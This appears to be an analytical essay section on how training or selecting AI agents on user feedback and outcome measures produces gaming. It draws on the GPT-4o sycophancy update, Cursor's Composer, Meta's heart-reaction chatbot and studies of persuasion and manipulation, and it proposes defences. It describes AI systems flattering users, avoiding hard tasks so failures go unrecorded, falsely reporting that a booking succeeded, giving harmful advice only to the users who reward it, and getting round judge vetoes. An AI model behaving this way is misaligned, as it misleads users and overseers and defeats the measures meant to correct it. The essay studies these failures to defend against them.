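Shapira and colleagues tested the predicted direction on questions where the user suggests a wrong answer. For each question, reward models scored 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. On roughly 30% to 40% of questions, the agreeing replies scored higher on average. Choosing the highest-scoring of several new replies then made agreement more common on those questions and less common on the others.

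Real training only approximates the ideal solution, so here too the direction of an effect should carry over to evolving agents more reliably than its size.

### User ratings and the GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users and encouraged their anger and impulsive plans. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company trains its models by reinforcement learning on a weighted mix of reward signals, and for this update it added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. It also made other changes, including to how the model used memory and fresher data. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy (excessive agreement and flattery) in check.

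A small change in weights can have this effect. Suppose a flattering reply loses 0.1 on the primary signal and gains 0.3 on user ratings. If ratings have weight *w* and the primary signal has the rest, flattery changes the total score by

0.3*w* − 0.1(1 − *w*)

This is negative when *w* is below 0.25 and positive when *w* is above it. Training therefore makes flattery rarer at a weight of 0.2 but more common at 0.3, even though the primary signal penalises it equally at both weights.

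OpenAI had several warnings and reassurances before the release:

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Offline tests | Generally good, but none specifically tracked sycophancy |
| A/B test on a small number of users | Users seemed to like the new version |
| Hands-on testing by experts | Some felt that the behaviour was slightly off, and some were concerned about tone and style |

OpenAI released the update because users had responded well to it, and later called that decision wrong. It finished the rollout on 25 April and began restoring the previous version three days later.

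The A/B test couldn't have provided much independent evidence. OpenAI says such tests measure thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. The new reward was already training the model to earn users' approval, so a test of their approval was likely to go well whether or not the replies had improved. The experts applied a different standard, and OpenAI overruled them. It has since promised to let concerns about behaviour block a release even when the A/B results look good.

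In this case, adding a signal from real users made the mixture worse. It is less clear how much of the damage came from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, because OpenAI changed several things at once and calls its explanation an early assessment.

Researchers at Meta ran a more controlled comparison. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained three versions of a chatbot that differed only in the weight on predicted "Love" reactions, the heart symbols that users can attach to a reply. The other rewards came from models that scored helpfulness and safety. During training, the system generated four replies to a prompt and updated the chatbot on the best one, which closely resembles keeping the top quarter of a population. The researchers then tested all three versions on live users:

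| Weight on predicted hearts | Heart reactions | Helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Baseline | Baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Users often give hearts at the end of a pleasant conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. At the highest weight, the chatbot sometimes kept saying goodbye to a user who was still writing. Han and colleagues saw no such repetition at a weight of 0.1, but that version still said "bye" nearly three times as often as the baseline and asked about half as many follow-up questions.

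The model that predicted hearts had looked trustworthy because, across ten earlier chatbots, its average prediction had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in real heart reactions. Nobody had trained those chatbots to earn hearts, so the correlation could not show what optimising for hearts would do. Real users did give more hearts, as the model predicted, but hearts are only loosely related to useful replies, and predicting them more accurately would not have fixed that.

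### Hard cases that leave no record

Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, uses reinforcement learning to train its coding model, Composer, on how customers respond to the model's work. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe the process in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*. Cursor deploys a version of the model, collects billions of tokens of user interactions and converts them into rewards. It then adjusts the model's weights, tests the new version for regressions and releases it if the results are good. Each cycle takes about five hours.

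In an A/B test of Composer 1.5, agent edits persisted in customers' code 2.28% more often, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and delays fell by 10.3%. These are small improvements on measures that customers probably care about. Cursor has since released Composer 2.5.

The loop also rewarded ways of avoiding failure. Composer calls tools to read files or run commands, and Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid call. On tasks where the model was likely to fail, an invalid call therefore kept the failure out of the training data. Invalid calls became more common on such tasks until Cursor started counting them as negative examples.

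The second problem was that Composer could avoid a penalty by asking a clarifying question instead of editing. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made, so it wasn't penalised for code it didn't write. Suppose a good edit earns +1, a bad one −1 and a question 0. On a task with a 20% chance of success, editing earns −0.6 on average, so asking a question is the better choice. Cursor's actual reward never started to favour editing again, and the editing rate would have kept falling steeply if Cursor hadn't noticed the trend through monitoring and changed the reward function.

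The same thing could happen with support agents. Suppose an agent faces 60 easy tasks, of which it can solve 90%, and 40 hard ones, of which it can solve 20%. If it attempts them all, it solves 54 + 8 = 62. A second agent with the same skills has inherited a habit of triggering an error on every hard task, so it solves only 54. Its score depends on how the shop treats the other 40:

| Treatment of the 40 hard tasks | Score of the agent that avoids them | Offspring relative to the agent that attempts them, at β = 5 |
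|---|---|---|
| They vanish from the records | 54 / 60 = 90% | 4.1 |
| The shop fills in the 62% average | 78.8 / 100 = 79% | 2.3 |
| They count as failures | 54 / 100 = 54% | 0.67 |

Only the last treatment favours the agent that helps more customers. More data would not correct the first two, because the agent's own behaviour is why the cases are missing.

Counting every avoided task as a failure can also be unfair. If the agent passes a hard case to a staff member who solves it, the customer is better off than if the agent had tried it with a 20% chance of success. The shop should record the customer's final result, minus the cost of the staff time. A fixed credit for every handover would be a mistake, because with any credit above 0.2 the agent would score higher on average by handing over such a case than by trying it, even if nobody follows up.

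Jackson and colleagues argue that real users make cheating harder to get away with. A model that cheats in a simulated environment just gets a higher score, but a real user who wanted working code will object, so each attempted cheat in effect becomes a bug report. They add that if the reward accurately measures what users want, raising it improves the model by definition.

Users' objections can correct a bad habit only if users notice it, respond in time and have their responses counted in the reward. Cursor was discarding examples in which Composer made broken tool calls, so users' responses to them didn't count. When Composer asked clarifying questions instead of editing code, users had no bad edit to reject. Many users liked GPT-4o's flattery, so they didn't notice it as a problem. Users may also respond too late, because Composer usually gets its feedback within an hour and a fault in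 the code may not appear for weeks.

If persistence, one of the success measures, is measured per edit, a model that avoids risky edits will score higher even if it completes less work. The published A/B results can't rule this out because they don't include the number of edits each version made. Data from real users can expose cheating that a simulator might never reveal, but only if developers check measures outside the reward.

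### Audiences that reward false claims

An outcome measure can record people's choices perfectly and still reward an agent for misleading them. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small language models to write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. For each product, candidate or news story, each model wrote two messages, and 20 simulated people chose between them. The model then trained on the one most of them preferred. This method selects winners once and then trains the model to imitate them, so it is closer to evolution than most reinforcement learning is.

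A second version of the method also trained the model to predict the audience's comments. With that version, the results on new products, candidates and stories were:

| Task and model | Wins against the untrained model | Misleading or false messages, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.91% → 1.27% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.28% → 2.60% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.70% → 7.23% |
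| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.08% → 6.41% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.66% → 4.79% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.78% → 5.53% |

False content increased in five of the six rows, although the models had instructions to stay truthful. In one example, a trained model described a watch case as silicone when the product description did not mention silicone.

The relative increases can make the effect look larger than it is. The abstract reports a 6.3% increase in sales with 14.0% more deceptive marketing, but these figures come from different versions of the training method, and the 14.0% is an increase of only 0.32 percentage points. In a separate test, real people preferred the trained Llama model's sales pitch in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56.2%. Because so few additional pitches were misleading, false claims could explain only a small part of that advantage. The social media result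 for Qwen is stronger evidence of a harmful side effect, but AI models made both judgements, with GPT-4o-mini playing the audience and GPT-4o identifying the false content.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 language models on 707 political issues with 76,977 people, and checked 466,769 of the models' claims. Further training made models up to 51% more persuasive, and prompting made them up to 27% more persuasive. Where these methods increased persuasion, they also reduced factual accuracy. The study trained individual models rather than evolving a population, but it suggests that the more persuasive variants available to selection can also be the less accurate ones.

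An earlier experiment resembled the false refund more closely. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained models through repeated rounds of reinforcement learning on simulated thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In one setting, the model tried to book a ticket, but the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users disliked hearing about the error, and over several rounds the model learned to say that the booking had succeeded. The models were small by current standards and the users were simulated, so the experiment shows that this kind of training can produce such behavior but gives little evidence of how often it does in practice.

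In another setting, only 2% of users rewarded harmful advice. The model learned to recognise them from background information and gave the harmful advice mainly to them. This behaviour is hard to notice in an average score. If it changed every rating from those users from bad to good, it would raise an agent's average by only 0.02. At β = 5, it could still spread from 1% of a large population to about 17% in 30 generations.

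### Advertising text trained on clicks

Outcome data can also produce real improvements. In *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning*, Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues (2025) trained a Meta model that suggests new wordings for advertisements. They trained a reward model on the click rates of past advertisements that differed only in their text, then used it to guide reinforcement learning. For ten weeks, Meta randomly gave 34,849 advertisers either this model or an earlier one trained to imitate selected examples.

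Advertisers with the new model had a 6.7% higher click rate, a rise from about 3.1% to 3.3% of views. The 95% confidence interval for the increase is wide, from about 1% to 13%. These advertisers also created 18.5% more ad variations, which suggests that they found the proposals more useful.

Several features of the set-up limited the opportunities for gaming. The training penalised long text and large departures from the original model. There was only one round of training, on old data, so no later round could build on a trick that worked. Advertisers also had to choose a text before anyone saw it, and they have reason to reject wording that would embarrass them or attract useless clicks. An evolutionary loop that ran for 30 generations without human approval would lack most of these protections.

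Jiang and colleagues used clicks because purchases, the real goal, were too rare and noisy to train on. The randomized test shows that clicks really increased, but misleading advertisements can attract clicks too. The study does not show that the advertisements became more truthful or sold more goods.

### Harm to people who give no rating

The person who rates an agent may also benefit from it at someone else's expense. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, asked 800 people to discuss a real conflict from their own lives with either a flattering chatbot or one that didn't automatically take their side. Those with the flattering chatbot rated its replies 9% higher and were more willing to use it again. They were also 25% more convinced they had been right and 10% less willing to repair the relationship.

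The other person in the conflict gave no rating, so if a developer selected on user approval, that person's interests would affect the score only if the user cared about them. The experiment shows the relation between approval and behaviour that selection would act on. It doesn't show flattery spreading, because it involved no training. The final version, published in *Science* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), covers three experiments with 2,405 people and again found that flattery made people less willing to take responsibility and repair relationships.

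### Matching defences to the problem

These cases involve different faults in the outcome measure, and a defence against one may do nothing against another:

| How an agent can raise its record | In the support example | Main defence |
|---|---|---|
| The measure differs from true value | Cheerful replies earn good ratings without solving the problem | Several outcomes, some of them closer to V |
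| The agent persuades the people measured | A customer believes a false promise | Records that customers don't supply, such as payments |
| Failures go unrecorded | Difficult conversations end in an error and drop out | Counting every assigned case |
| The agent gets easier cases | Difficult customers give up and start again with another agent | Random assignment |
| Other people bear the cost | The agent wins approval by charging refunds to a blameless seller | A held-out check that includes those people |

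Agents with equal skills can have very different results if one gets easier tasks. The agent that solved 62% of its tasks would solve 76% if 80 of them were easy and 20 hard. If the shop assigns customers at random, no agent can gain from a better mix. Each customer also has to stay on the first agent's record, or the agent could improve its mix later by driving away difficult customers. Random assignment does not protect against persuasion, since an agent that misleads its randomly assigned customers will still get good ratings.

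Using several outcomes helps if a trick that raises one doesn't raise them all. The shop could combine ratings with payment records and repeat contacts by email or telephone. *RELATE* (2026), a reinforcement learning system for advertising text, similarly rewards quality and diversity as well as the conversion rate. The GPT-4o case shows that adding signals doesn't in itself prevent gaming. Adding user ratings to a mixture that already rewarded pleasant replies could easily increase flattery, while checking whether the advice was sound might have reduced it.

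A held-out check has to measure something that selection has not already rewarded, and it should use real conversations. Williams and colleagues found that their manipulative models often scored about the same on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity as they had before training, because those tests did not include the situations that triggered the harmful behaviour. The shop could ask staff with access to the order database to review a random sample of each agent's conversations. If an agent treats only 2% of customers harmfully, a sample of 100 conversations has an 87% chance of including at least one such case.

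Cursor uses its pre-release tests to decide which versions go into service, so they are not held-out checks. At one version every five hours, it would make up to 144 of these decisions a month. Such tests are useful for screening versions, but the developer needs other tests to find out whether the screening still works.

### When the judge should restrain the outcome measure

Without gaming, the best outcome weight approaches 1 as data accumulate. This changes when G is present. If V, B, G and the noise are independent, the weight that raises V most in the next generation is

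*w*\* = (var(B) + judge noise) / (var(B) + judge noise + var(G) + outcome noise / *n*)

Suppose that the variance of G is 1 and the other figures are the same as in the running example. If the shop keeps the top fifth of its agents, the results are:

| Outcomes per agent | Best weight without gaming | Best weight with gaming | Change in V | Change in B | Change in G |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.50 | 0.40 | +0.94 | +0.57 | +0.38 |
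| 100 | 0.80 | 0.57 | +1.03 | +0.44 | +0.59 |
| Unlimited | 1.00 | 0.67 | +1.08 | +0.36 | +0.72 |

The last three columns use the weight that works best when candidates game the outcome measure. Even with unlimited outcomes, the judge's score should keep a third of the weight. Selection on outcomes alone would raise V by only 0.99, and G would grow just as fast.

The judge is useful here because its errors are independent of the gaming. If a false promise raises both the judge's rating and the outcome score by 0.1, it raises the combined score by 0.1 however the two are weighted. The judge can correct for gaming of the outcome measure only if it has information that the customer lacks. For example, a judge that sees the order log can check whether the agent issued a refund.

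Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty that stops training from making agreement with users' mistakes more common. In the simplest case, where agreeing adds a fixed bonus to the reward, the penalty equals the bonus. They haven't tested whether the penalty preserves the other benefits of training. They also warn that the detector used to identify such agreement would make errors that a model could learn to exploit.

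Han and colleagues suggest a different restraint, rewarding predicted hearts only when an AI judge gives a high helpfulness score. They expect this to allow a natural goodbye and block repeated ones, but they have not tried it.

Williams and colleagues tested AI judges that could veto harmful conversations before training. In the booking task, the vetoes stopped the model from falsely claiming success, but it learned to talk users out of booking instead. In other settings, the model became harmful even though the judges had removed most of the harmful examples, apparently because it learned from borderline ones. Most versions of the test discarded the vetoed conversations, as Cursor had done with broken tool calls. Counting them as negative examples did not clearly help, so the harmful behavior that the judges failed to detect probably contributed to the problem as well.

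For the shop, a false promise that the judge catches should cost the agent more than an ordinary failure. Suppose an agent makes false promises only in cases it would otherwise fail. A failure scores 0, an undetected false promise scores 1, and a detected one scores −*P*. If the judge detects a share *q* of them, the average score of a false promise is

(1 − *q*) − *qP*

With *P* = 0, selection favours the habit unless the judge catches every case. To prevent this, *P* has to be greater than 0.25 if the judge catches 80% of cases, and greater than 1 if it catches half. If the judge sometimes mistakes true promises for false ones, a large penalty risks favouring agents that avoid promising refunds even to customers who are owed one.
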